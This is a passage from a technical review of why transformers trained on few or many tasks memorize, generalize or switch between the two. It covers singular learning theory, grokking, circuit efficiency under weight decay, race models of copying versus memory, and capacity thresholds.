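| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | Memorizing |

The complex solution takes over after about 54,500 samples. If the loss gap were only 0.005, it would take over after about 116,700.

This looks much like the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, except that their complexity penalty stays fixed while this one grows slowly. More importantly, Wurgaft and colleagues put the preference for simplicity into the prior. In singular learning theory, the preference appears even if all settings of the weights are equally likely beforehand, because a simple function leaves more of the weights free to vary.

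### Measuring the trade-off in a transformer

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used this trade-off to explain transience in the regression task of Raventós and colleagues. They trained copies of a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights, all from the same starting weights, for 150,000 steps with no penalty on large weights. The number of training tasks ($M$ in the paper) ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one further run used an endless supply of new tasks. Each fixed set of tasks contained all the smaller sets, so one task appeared in every run that used a fixed set.

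To compare the runs, the researchers recorded every checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 sequences from the shared task. With 16 predictions per sequence, this gave a list of 8,192 numbers for each checkpoint. *Joint trajectory principal component analysis* then finds the directions in which these lists vary most across all the runs, so each run can be drawn as a path along those directions. The first direction mostly tracked progress on the shared task. The second aligned with the difference between ridge regression and the memorizing predictors, although the researchers had included neither in the analysis.

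With few tasks, the paths led straight to the memorizing predictor. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first bent towards ridge regression, and the bend grew with the number of tasks. With 362 or more, they went to ridge regression and stayed there. The two plotted directions captured only 27.5% of the variation, and even a random walk can produce curved paths in such a plot. Carroll and colleagues thought the bends were real because the error on new tasks fell and rose at the same times. That error was lowest at about step 2,570 with 16 tasks and step 14,700 with 128.

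Their explanation has three cases.

| Number of tasks | Memorizing compared with ridge regression | Expected path |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower loss, much lower coefficient | Straight to memorizing |
| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher coefficient | Ridge regression, then memorizing |
| High | Slightly lower loss, much higher coefficient | Ridge regression until training ends |

Checking this requires the coefficients. An ideal predictor is only a formula and has no weights, so the researchers measured finished networks instead. Networks trained on few tasks stood in for memorizing, and the network trained on endless tasks stood in for ridge regression. The estimate is

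$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\text{average of } \ell(w) - \ell(w^*)\bigr),$$

where $w^*$ is the trained network's weights, $\ell$ is the loss, and the average runs over nearby settings $w$. To find these settings, a computer starts at $w^*$ and takes thousands of small gradient steps with random noise added, while a weak pull keeps the weights from wandering off. The constant $n\beta$, here 30, sets how strongly the procedure favours low loss. Each direction in which the loss rises like a bowl adds $1/(2n\beta)$ to the average, however steep the bowl is, and a flat direction adds nothing. A bowl with $d$ weights therefore gives $d/2$, as it should.

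The measured coefficients partly followed the expected pattern. The coefficient for memorizing rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where transience began. With very few tasks, memorizing was therefore both more accurate and simpler for this network than ridge regression. The file sizes that Wurgaft and colleagues used did not reveal a similar case in their classification task. Above 32 tasks, the coefficient for memorizing unexpectedly stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues suspect that networks in this range carry out the memorizing predictor only approximately. With many tasks, they could not measure the coefficient for memorizing because no network reached that solution.

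The estimates are somewhat uncertain. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested the estimator on two-layer linear networks, for which the theoretical value is known. The estimates rose with the width of the hidden layer, as the theory predicts, but were roughly 12% too low. An error of that size would matter little when comparing trends but more when predicting timing.

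Carroll and colleagues didn't try to predict timing. The theory has no rule for converting training steps into samples. If each training sequence counted as one sample, the crossover at 54,500 samples in the example above would come after only 53 of their training steps. Wurgaft and colleagues converted steps into samples by fitting an exponent and a constant to the networks' behaviour.

Carroll and colleagues also estimated the coefficient during training. In some runs, it jumped around the time the network began to move away from ridge regression, as expected if the network was switching to a more complex solution. In runs with more tasks, the jump was faint or absent. The coefficient generally declined late in training in nearly all the runs, which may have hidden the jump.

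The task-diversity threshold is a bigger problem for the theory. Since $n$ eventually outgrows $\log n$, a network should eventually adopt the solution with lower loss, however small the advantage, yet the networks with 362 or more tasks never left ridge regression. Short training does not obviously explain this, because near the threshold the error on new tasks was lowest at around step 30,000, with four fifths of training left. Smaller transformers had slightly lower thresholds, so capacity may play a part. Another possibility is that networks become less able to change as training goes on. Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion. On this view, the training process is non-Bayesian, whereas Raventós and colleagues had applied that description to the finished network's predictions.

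### Whether gradient descent acts like a Bayesian learner

Carroll and colleagues measured the loss and the coefficient, but they had to assume that gradient descent trades them off roughly as a Bayesian learner would. This assumption draws the main objection to the approach, because a Bayesian learner considers all settings of the weights at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path and may never come near the best region. Levine describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning and its extension to gradient descent as an open problem.

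Defenders reply that each step of ordinary training uses a random batch of data, and the resulting noise makes training behave more like Bayesian sampling. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) argues that noisy gradient descent with a constant learning rate can do approximate Bayesian inference if its settings are right. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), a close match requires noise that is equally strong in every direction and stays the same throughout training. Neural networks don't generally meet this condition. Explanations of transience need a looser hypothesis, which is stated in *You Are What You Eat* (2025): at each step, gradient descent favours the solutions that a Bayesian learner would favour after some number of samples, and that number grows as training goes on.

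More recent theory supports parts of this. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the learning coefficient describes the pores. They conclude that the weights settle into a modified version of the Bayesian distribution, with less probability where gradient descent cannot easily reach. The derivation assumes large batches and a coefficient that is nearly constant in each region. It therefore explains more about where training settles than about how it moves from one solution to another, which is the part needed to explain transience.

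*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds a direct cause of the preference. When noise is added to gradient descent and the loss is already near zero, the noise pulls the weights towards regions with more room, and the pull becomes extremely strong near those regions. This result fits grokking better than transience, because in transience the two solutions have different losses.

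In grokking, the memorizing and generalizing solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, so the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower coefficient from the start. The formula can't explain why the network memorizes first unless the smaller terms it omits outweigh that advantage. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the theory only to determine which solution is preferable, and relies on experiments to study when the switch happens.

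In one study, researchers trained a two-layer network to add numbers modulo 53 and repeated the run 100 times. The coefficient, estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums improved. This pattern would be expected if the network moved from a complex solution to a simpler one. But the average curvature of the loss surface, an older measure, rose and fell in nearly the same way until the network had generalized, so the coefficient added little information about the switch itself.

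The paper's formulas support this ordering less than its measurements do. For the network in this experiment, the formulas give a coefficient of at most about 27,000 for the memorizing solution, calculated with the first layer frozen, and about 81,000 for a typical generalizing solution. Cullen and colleagues call the second figure a reference value and say that a trained network may fall below it, but it would have to fall far below to fit the ordering.

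Lakkapragada tested whether the waiting time before the switch depends exponentially on the change in free energy, a hypothesis borrowed from the chemistry of reaction rates. Of 500 small networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked. Their waiting times followed the predicted trend, but the trend explained little of the variation. In a second experiment, on tiny networks that learn in several stages, even the direction of the trend depended on how the analysis identified a stage. In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the barrier between two states, but Lakkapragada measured only the difference in free energy between the states.

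A more modest use of the theory is measurement. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites several studies in which changes in the coefficient during training corresponded to qualitative changes in behaviour. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as its own small Bayesian model. This allows measurements at any point along the training path but doesn't explain why training follows that path.

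Levine suggests trying to connect the two kinds of learning in deep linear networks first, since theorists can solve the equations for both. Even there, part of the problem is finding the right definition, because the local learning coefficient describes the area around a minimum, but during a plateau the weights are near a saddle point. Levine asks for a version of the coefficient that works at saddle points, and for a proof or disproof of the claim that it rises as the loss falls.

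### Circuits that need smaller weights

Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, offers a more direct reason for a network to replace one solution with another. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Once it gets all its training examples right, it can still lower the loss by raising the logits of the right answers, which makes it more confident. This generally takes larger weights, and weight decay adds a cost for them:

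$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is their overall size, or *norm*, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces large logits from small weights.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that grokking happens when the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. The network memorizes first. Once the generalizing circuit starts to grow, strengthening it and weakening the memorizing circuit lowers the total loss, even though the network already answers every training example correctly.

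They first showed that these conditions are enough to produce grokking in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and one correct only on the training data. Gradient descent adjusted the strength of each table. Each strength was the product of two numbers, so it grew slowly from a small starting value, as in a deep linear network. When the general table was more efficient but slower to grow, the simulation grokked. When it was slower and less efficient, it never took over. When both tables could grow at the same speed, the simulation generalized without a delay.

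The theory's predictions follow from how dataset size affects the two circuits. A generalizing circuit can handle extra examples with the same weights, but a memorizing circuit needs larger weights to store them. Suppose the generalizing circuit needs weights of norm 20 to produce a certain logit, while the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 10 for 500 examples, 20 for 1,500 and 30 for 3,000. The two are equally efficient at 1,500 examples, the *critical dataset size*. Changing the strength of weight decay, $\alpha$, should not change this size, because $\alpha$ multiplies the weight penalty for both circuits.

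If a network that has already grokked is then trained on fewer examples than the critical number, it should lose its general ability, because memorizing is now more efficient than generalizing. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*. The prediction is unusual because neural networks often forget old skills when they train on new data, but here the researchers only remove examples.

They tested the theory on one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 113. To measure how large the weights had to be for memorizing, they trained networks on random labels, which have no pattern to find. For generalizing, they selected networks in which the circuit built from waves accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. Memorizing needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but generalizing did not. Results varied a lot between runs, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than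 some generalizing ones.

Ungrokking also happened as predicted. When the researchers moved networks from the full dataset to a small part of it, accuracy on the remaining sums dropped from near 100% to near zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes. The drop came at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay, and other tasks gave similar results. This is good evidence for the theory, because weight decay drives the process, so one might easily have expected stronger weight decay to move the threshold.

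Near the critical dataset size, both circuits might survive together and leave the network with middling accuracy. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling accuracy, one at 83%. But many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the partly successful runs would have done the same with more time.

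Ungrokking resembles transience, but it is caused by a change in the training data, which stay the same in transience. The theory may still explain why a penalty on large weights seemed to preserve in-context learning in the experiments of Singh and colleagues. Varma and colleagues suggest that this happened because copying from the context is the more efficient strategy when there are many items to memorize. The theory can't explain the transience in Carroll and colleagues' networks, which were trained without weight decay.

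Other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, although it is slower and harder to produce. This is also a problem for the theory. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has a built-in bias similar to that of weight decay, but weaker. They measured the logits and the weights, but they assumed that the generalizing circuit is slower to learn and did not explain why. The theory also assumes two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between, which is plausible for modular addition but less so for a task with many parts.

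Later work bears on the theory without testing it directly. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* addresses how long the delay lasts but not which circuit comes to dominate. Cullen and colleagues found that the local learning coefficient kept falling after accuracy had stopped changing, and they think weight decay was still simplifying the network. This would fit the idea that weight decay slowly removes leftover memorized answers, but they did not measure the two circuits separately.

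### Laws for coarse quantities

The local learning coefficient and the weight norm can rank the same two solutions differently. The coefficient depends on how many ways the weights can move without raising the loss, while the norm depends on how far the weights are from zero. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether deep learning minimizes any single measure of complexity and, if so, whether that measure is program length, circuit size, the weight norm or something else. Researchers have precise answers only for very specific settings.

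Simon and colleagues hope to settle such questions with their proposed learning mechanics. Physicists can describe a gas by a few summary quantities without following every molecule. Learning mechanics would similarly start from the rule that updates the weights and predict coarse quantities, such as the loss or the curvature of the loss surface, precisely enough to test by experiment. Neural networks suit such experiments unusually well because researchers can record every weight and gradient.

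One existing example concerns learning rates. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider, so settings that work for a small model may not work for a large one. Theorists studying infinitely wide networks found a way to rescale the starting weights and learning rates so that the best setting stays nearly constant as width changes. Engineers can then tune a small model and reuse its settings in a large one. The theory doesn't fully explain why the method works so well, since real networks are far from infinitely wide.

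Another result partly addresses the concern that derivations from gradient flow apply only to unrealistically small steps. When each step uses the whole dataset, gradient descent with larger steps behaves much like gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature. Theorists have not yet fully extended this result to random batches or commonly used optimizers.

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the reverse-engineering of circuits) to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They relate the three loosely to Marr's levels, with physics at the level of implementation. Rational analysis has no obvious place in this scheme, because it starts from the training data instead of the model's behaviour. Simon and colleagues discuss theories based on compression separately. They expect an account of that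 kind to prove correct, but think someone still has to explain how the network and its training carry out the compression. In their view, singular learning theory has the same goal as learning mechanics but uses different tools.

They expect learning mechanics (the physics) and circuit research (the biology) to help each other. Circuit researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, that a circuit occupies a limited set of components, and that only a few features matter for any one input. Learning mechanics could show when training produces networks like that. It could also explain why a circuit forms, much as evolution explains why an organ exists.

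Circuit researchers find mechanisms for theorists to explain. For example, their discoveries of induction heads and of the waves that networks use for modular addition have led theorists to study how gradient descent produces them. Circuit researchers also pay close attention to the structure of the training data, which theorists tend to simplify heavily.

Learning mechanics is still mostly a plan. It has no general solvable model of a network that is nonlinear both in its inputs and in how its weights change, and it can't yet explain why Adam and Muon train large language models better than plain gradient descent. It also assumes that simple laws for coarse quantities exist. In support, Simon and colleagues point out that networks with different designs often learn similar internal representations, although the degree of similarity depends on how they are compared.

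They also expect the theory to fail in many small or handcrafted settings, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic networks. A two-layer transformer trained on a fixed list of artificial regression tasks could easily be such a setting. Learning mechanics might therefore succeed with large models and still leave transience in these small ones unexplained.

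## Complexity or learning speed as the cause of generalization

A network trained on enough different tasks generalizes to new ones, even though memorizing the training tasks would give it a lower training loss. One explanation is that memorizing becomes too complex as the number of tasks grows, or that they no longer fit in the network. The other is that memorizing becomes too slow, so the network learns a general solution first, even when it has more than enough capacity to memorize them all.

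The effect of network size fits both explanations. When Raventós and colleagues made their smaller transformer wider or deeper, it needed more tasks before it generalized, though widening their larger one made no difference. A bigger network can store a longer list of tasks, but it may also memorize the same list faster. To tell the explanations apart, we need to know how long each solution takes to form.

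### A model with separate parts for copying and memory

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, worked out these times for a simple classification task, which Wurgaft and colleagues later adapted. They drew $D$ random items ($K$ in the paper), each a list of 63 numbers, and randomly labeled each one +1 or −1. A training sequence shows 100 labeled items and then repeats one of them without its label. They used new items to test copying from the context and familiar items with no match in the context to test memory.

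The transformer has one attention layer followed by an MLP. With far fewer than 10,000 items, it memorized the labels and never learned to copy. With far more, it suddenly learned to copy instead of memorizing the labels.

To explain this, they built a simpler model in which the attention head only copies, the MLP only memorizes, and the output adds their two scores. Two order parameters describe the attention head. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly attention favours items similar to the target, and $w$ sets how much the retrieved labels affect the output. In a context of $C$ unrelated items ($N$ in the paper), the matching item receives a share of attention equal to

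$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+C-1}.$$

With 100 items, this is 1% when $\beta=0$, 60% when $\beta=5$, and 99.6% when $\beta=10$. The network can copy reliably once $\beta$ and $w$ are both large.

Early in training, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{C}\left(e^{\beta}-c_2w\right),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{C}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

Here $c_1$ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. It starts near 1/2 and falls towards zero as the MLP memorizes. The coefficient $c_2$ lies between 0 and 1 and slows the growth of $w$. Both equations divide by $C$ because one matching item among 100 has little influence, so learning is slow at first. As $w$ grows, it raises $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ makes both grow faster, so copying appears abruptly after a long plateau.

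Memorizing affects copying only through $c_1$ and $c_2$. If the MLP already gets most labels right, copying has little loss left to remove and grows more slowly. Until copying has formed, it has almost no effect on how fast the MLP memorizes, so copying has to form before the MLP finishes memorizing.

### The condition for learning to copy

Suppose that the supply of items is endless, so that the MLP can't memorize and $c_1$ stays at 1/2. If we ignore $c_2$ and start from $w=0$ and $\beta=\beta_0$, dividing one equation by the other gives $w\,dw=d\beta$, and so $w=\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}$. Putting this into the equation for $\beta$ gives the time that copying takes to form:

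$$t_{\text{copy}} = 2C\int_{\beta_0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\beta}}{\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}}\,d\beta=\sqrt{2\pi}\;C\,e^{-\beta_0}.$$

It is proportional to the length of the context and depends exponentially on the random starting value $\beta_0$.

With a finite number of items, the MLP's progress slows copying down. Nguyen and Reddy handle this with a clock that slows as the MLP memorizes:

$$I_D(t)=2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt'.$$

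The clock runs at normal speed while the MLP is guessing. Copying forms when the clock reaches $t_{\text{copy}}$, and if the MLP finishes memorizing before then, the clock stops and copying never forms. The network therefore learns to copy if

$$t_{\text{copy}}<I_D(\infty).$$

This condition makes the dispute measurable. If the MLP has too little capacity to memorize all the items, $I_D(\infty)$ is infinite and copying always forms eventually, as the capacity explanation requires. If $I_D(\infty)$ is finite, whether copying forms depends on learning speed. The data can also make $I_D(\infty)$ infinite. When a few items are common and a great many are rare, most of the remaining loss comes from rare items that the MLP has not memorized, which favours copying.

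Nguyen and Reddy measured $I_D(\infty)$ by training MLPs on their own with 500 to 50,000 items. It was finite throughout, so the MLP had room for several times more items than the threshold of about 10,000. It also grew as $D^{\nu}$, with $\nu$ about 0.7. Doubling the number of items therefore makes memorizing take about 62% longer, while $t_{\text{copy}}$ stays the same. Setting the two times equal gives the threshold

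$$D^*\propto\left(C\,e^{-\beta_0}\right)^{1/\nu}.$$

### Tests on the full transformer

Nguyen and Reddy stress that they did not derive the simpler model from the transformer. It is a guess about which parts matter, so they tested its predictions on the transformer.

With $\nu=0.7$, the threshold should grow as the context length to the power 1/0.7, or 1.43. The measured power was 1.41, so doubling the context multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. This agreement is strong evidence for the model, because $\nu$ came from MLPs trained alone and nobody adjusted it to fit the transformer. The model predicts only how the threshold changes with context length, not its actual value.

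To test the formation time, they trained about 100 networks for each context length, drawing new items at every step so that the networks could not memorize them. The median time to learn copying was proportional to the context length, as predicted, though a few runs took much longer than the rest. The median also grew linearly with context length in a two-layer transformer.

The model also explains why runs near the threshold split into two groups. Suppose that copying would take 250 units of time (an invented number) without competition, and that the MLP's errors decay exponentially.

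| Time the MLP takes to memorize, $I_D(\infty)$ | When copying forms |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 |
| 500 | 350 |
| 300 | 540 |
| 260 | 850 |
| 250 or less | Never |

A long delay occurs only if the two times are almost equal. Most runs should therefore learn to copy fairly early or not at all, and small differences in $\beta_0$ determine which. The results of about 250 runs with 9,666 items matched this prediction, with few runs in between.

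A further test changed only the balance of labels. Normally, a context contains slightly more of one label by chance, and the target is slightly more likely to have that label. Before the network can match any items, it benefits slightly from reading the labels, and this pushes $w$ in the direction that copying needs. With exactly 50 labels of each kind, this benefit disappears, and $w$ and $\beta$ can drift into negative values from which copying does not form. As predicted, the threshold rose sharply and many more runs failed to learn copying. The list of items was no shorter and copying was no more complicated, so explanations based on capacity or program length would not predict this.

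### Where program length gives the wrong answer

The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues weighs the lower loss of memorizing against its greater complexity. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the target is an exact copy of an item in the context, so an ideal copier makes no errors and memorizing cannot achieve a lower loss. Memorizing 1,000 items means storing 63,000 numbers, far more than a short copying program needs. The formula would therefore predict copying however long training lasts. Yet the transformers trained on few items memorized them and never learned to copy.

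Wurgaft and colleagues did not encounter this case because they tested a noisier version of the task, in which memorizing is more accurate. A measure of complexity based on the network itself might rank memorizing as simpler here, since an MLP can store labels without using attention for matching. It is harder to explain why networks with the same design and the same number of items reached different solutions depending on the random seed. A fixed complexity score for each solution can't account for that without some further source of chance.

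The evidence for learning speed as the cause is strong in this task, but the task suits that explanation unusually well because the MLP receives the target item directly and can memorize its label without using attention. In the attention-only network that Singh and colleagues studied, copying and memory shared a layer, and progress on one could help the other. Nguyen and Reddy also say that capacity may still matter in other settings.

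### Four strategies for Markov chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) introduced a task with more possible outcomes. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 Markov chains, each with ten possible items. The network can memorize or generalize, using counts of either single items or pairs. Gibson and colleagues later studied the same four strategies. After the sequence ABABAB, for example, single-item counts make A and B equally likely to come next, but pair counts make A much more likely. To memorize, the network uses the counts to identify which training chain produced the sequence.

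Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the strategies apart. The first was to shuffle a sequence, which leaves the single-item counts unchanged but destroys the information in pairs, so it disrupts only the pair-based strategies. The second was to detect memorizing by giving the network a new chain and checking whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an unrelated set of chains.

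With a medium number of chains, the network first relied on memorized chains, then generalized from pairs, and then slowly went back to memorized chains. A weighted average of the four ideal predictors matched its outputs almost perfectly. Weights fitted on familiar chains also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall. The researchers had to fit the weights separately at each checkpoint, so the average describes how the balance between predictors changes but does not explain which one dominates.

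A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it generalized from pairs. Park and colleagues think this is because the wider network memorizes faster, since it should be no worse at carrying out the general strategy. More storage space would also increase the number of chains needed.

### The circuits behind the strategies

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits for all four strategies by cutting one connection at a time and measuring how much the output changed. The network generalizes from pairs using a previous-token head and an induction head, which here averages what followed every earlier occurrence of the current item.

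To memorize using pairs, the network also first attends to the previous item, but the first MLP then turns each neighbouring pair into a list of numbers. The second attention layer averages these lists over the whole sequence into a single *task vector*, which identifies the chain. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current item to predict the next one. When the researchers replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the network made predictions for the second chain while reading a sequence from the first, which is direct evidence that the vector identifies the chain.

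To study how the induction head forms, the researchers reduced the transformer to eight adjustable numbers plus preferences for particular positions. The most important factors were the strength of attention to the previous item in the first layer and the strength of matching in the second. Each seems useless without the other, but training doesn't stall because the sequences contain weak hints that favour both. One is that the next item is slightly more likely than chance to repeat the item just before the current one. This has little to do with the final circuit, but it starts the first layer attending to the previous item. When the researchers removed this hint, the strength of that attention grew with the square of time instead of in proportion to time, as their theory predicted.

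They also predicted that the induction head would form in a time proportional to $C/\log C$, where $C$ is the sequence length. The prediction held in the reduced model and in a simplified two-layer transformer trained to predict only the last item. More elaborate optimizers and ways of encoding position introduced effects that the theory doesn't cover.

### Two thresholds

Gibson and colleagues found a lower threshold of about 94 chains for forming an induction head. With fewer chains, the network went from using single-item counts to memorizing and never formed one. Above the threshold, the induction head formed at about the same time regardless of the number of chains.

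They explain the lower threshold by the way a small early difference between two circuits grows during training. Suppose the output is a weighted average of the two circuits' predictions. Training raises the weight of whichever circuit currently predicts better, which weakens the learning signal to the other. A circuit can come to dominate this way even if the other would eventually have predicted better. With 94 chains and 64 random seeds, the runs again split into those that formed an induction head early and those that never did.

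Slowing down the first layer's attention to the previous item roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the second MLP the identity of each sequence's chain raised it tenfold. The first result is clearer, because the network's design, and therefore what it could store, did not change. The second intervention speeds up memorizing but also makes it simpler, since the network no longer has to identify the chain, so the increase fits both explanations.

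The upper threshold is the number of chains beyond which the network never memorizes. Gibson and colleagues estimated it at about 7,000 from how the generalizing phase lengthened as chains were added. A separate estimate was about 5,000, based on the falling share of chains that networks memorized. Both figures are extrapolations, and the researchers note that the loss keeps falling slowly, so a network that seems to have settled might still memorize later.

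To find the cause, they built a small model of the memorizing circuit alone and recorded how many chains it could handle before it stopped beating the generalizing predictor. Adding a layer to the MLP that encodes pairs made almost no difference. Removing a layer from the MLP that decodes the task vector cut the number to a tenth, and lengthening the task vector raised it steeply. The bottleneck therefore seems to be decoding the task vector into the right predictions rather than recognizing the chain. This supports a capacity limit in the small model but is less direct evidence about the full transformer.

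Gibson and colleagues say that the two thresholds reconcile the competing explanations, with speed setting the lower one and capacity the upper. The reconciliation works partly because earlier papers used "threshold" for different boundaries. Nguyen and Reddy measured the number of items below which copying never forms. Raventós and colleagues measured the number of tasks above which more training stops pulling the network away from ridge regression, and many of their networks below that number generalized for a while. Learning speed can explain Nguyen and Reddy's boundary, but explaining Raventós and colleagues' boundary requires a reason for generalization to last.

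It is less clear that capacity is that reason in the regression task. A list of 32,768 tasks with eight numbers each contains about 262,000 numbers, while a transformer of the size Raventós and colleagues used has roughly 1.6 million weights. So lack of space is not an obvious obstacle, although the network might still be unable to retrieve the tasks accurately.

The race may not require separate circuits either. Gibson and colleagues found that the circuit for memorizing can also generalize if its task vector is long enough and the training data contain enough chains. When they prevented the second attention layer from matching items, so that no induction head could form, a transformer with a long enough task vector still showed all four strategies. Turnbull and Simon go further and treat generalizing as an unfinished form of memorizing. Their learner with fixed features can't form new circuits,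 yet it followed the memorizing predictor with up to about four regression tasks and moved steadily towards ridge regression as the number of tasks rose to about 64.

### Choosing the more accurate predictor

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, explain the shift by the errors of the two strategies. Their model has a memorizing predictor $g$, which looks up the target item in a table, and a copying predictor $h$, which averages the labels in the context and gives more weight to similar items. A gate $\alpha$ chooses between them for each input:

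$$f=\alpha\,g+(1-\alpha)\,h.$$

The table becomes more accurate with every example of an item. Copying has an error that never goes away if some labels in the context are wrong for the target, because attention can't ignore them completely. With two possible labels, a context of eight items of which one has the wrong label, and the paper's limit on how sharply attention can focus, the loss from copying stays above about 0.02. If the table estimates probabilities by the standard method of adding one half to each count, then after $n$ examples that all have the same label it gives that label a probability of $(n+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, so its loss is about $1/(2n)$. The table is therefore better than copying after at most 25 examples of the item.

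The gate works item by item, so a network can memorize common items while still copying for rare ones. If all $D$ items are equally common, the network should switch to memory after a number of training examples proportional to $D$.

Chan and colleagues show that training can make roughly the right choice even though a network can't observe its errors on future data. Each new example tests the predictors before the network learns from it, so the loss on that example measures how well they do on unseen data. For the simple model, they prove that suitable learning rules eventually predict almost as well on average as the best fixed choice. Transformers trained on artificial data and on handwritten characters behaved similarly.

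Memorizing can be slow because there are too few examples, which would delay even a perfect learner. This explanation is closer to speed than to complexity. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* makes it precise for a solvable model of documents about different topics. No learner can specialize in the training topics until it has seen more items of text than the process generating the text has parameters, and the number of parameters grows with the number of topics. The amount of data needed for the in-context solution does not depend on the number of topics, so this solution comes first when there are enough topics.

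In Nguyen and Reddy's experiment, memorizing is slow mainly because gradient descent takes many steps to store what the network has already seen. Lack of data can't be the main cause, because with 128 sequences per step and 10,000 items, each item is the target about once every 78 steps, and a single example is enough to determine its label.

When copying and memory could be equally accurate, some of Chan and colleagues' networks kept copying or used both strategies. Their model does not explain why copying faded in Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments.

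### Comparing the predictions

| Explanation | Runs that differ only in random seed | Longer contexts | Very many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower loss against complexity | Same outcome | No fixed rule, because researchers refit the parameters for each length | Memorizing wins after a very long wait |
| Race between separate parts | Near the threshold, copying forms early or never | Copying takes time proportional to $C$ | Copying lasts unless a penalty removes it |
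| Race, then a capacity limit | Same split near the lower threshold | Induction head takes time proportional to $C/\log C$ | Generalizing lasts above the upper threshold |
| Relative errors | Same outcome | Copying gets worse if the extra labels are mostly wrong | Memory wins once each item has enough examples |

The clearest evidence comes from comparing seeds, since different runs had different outcomes in both the classification task and the Markov chain task. An average over many such runs could still look like a smooth mixture of two predictors, so the log-odds formula might describe the average well but not any single run.

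Context length is less decisive because the tasks differ. When the context length $C$ doubles from 256 to 512 items, a time proportional to $C$ also doubles, while one proportional to $C/\log C$ grows by a factor of about 1.8. In Turnbull and Simon's learner with fixed features, the number of examples needed to generalize grows with the square of the context length. Each result depends on how its learner builds the general solution, so there may be no universal law.

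Some researchers have worked on more than one of these explanations. Reddy worked on the race model, the study of two thresholds and the log-odds formula, and Park, Lubana and Tanaka worked on both the map of four strategies and the formula. Wurgaft and colleagues say the race model takes the competition for granted, while theirs is meant to explain where it comes from. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, however, the race model explains outcomes that the formula can't.

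### Whether generalization lasts

Raventós and colleagues checked whether their networks with many tasks were simply undertrained. In their smaller network, the training time needed to come closest to ridge regression grew regularly with the number of tasks, up to 1,024 tasks. If the pattern had continued, quadrupling the number of tasks would have multiplied that time by only about 1.9. Instead, networks with more tasks never reached their closest point during training, and above the threshold they learned much like a network with an endless supply of tasks. The researchers take this break in the pattern as evidence of a real change in how the networks learn, but acknowledge that their runs were finite and used a shrinking learning rate.

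Wurgaft and colleagues expect networks trained on many tasks to memorize eventually, but the time this takes can approach infinity as the memorizing and generalizing predictors become nearly identical. It would then hardly matter which one the network used. Gibson and colleagues expect generalization to last even when memorizing would be noticeably better on the training data, because the network can't implement the memorizing predictor.

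Theory supports both positions under different assumptions. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* concludes that transience is inevitable as the amount of training text grows, unless a limit on the network's parameters or its training prevents it. A gradient-flow calculation in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) gives a test loss that rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100. This reproduces the contrast Raventós and colleagues observed, but a loss that falls steadily over a finite time could still rise later.

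In Nguyen and Reddy's model, whether copying lasts depends on the penalty on large weights. Once copying has formed, it slows memorizing dramatically, because little loss remains. Without a penalty, $w$ keeps growing and copying stays. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on $w$, the best value of $w$ satisfies

$$w\,e^{w}=\frac{c_3}{\lambda},$$

where $c_3$ shrinks as the MLP memorizes. If $\lambda=0.001$, then $w$ is about 5.2 when $c_3=1$, 0.57 when $c_3=0.001$, and 0.01 when $c_3=0.00001$. Copying fades even though it is as accurate as memory, because memory makes it unnecessary and the penalty makes it costly.

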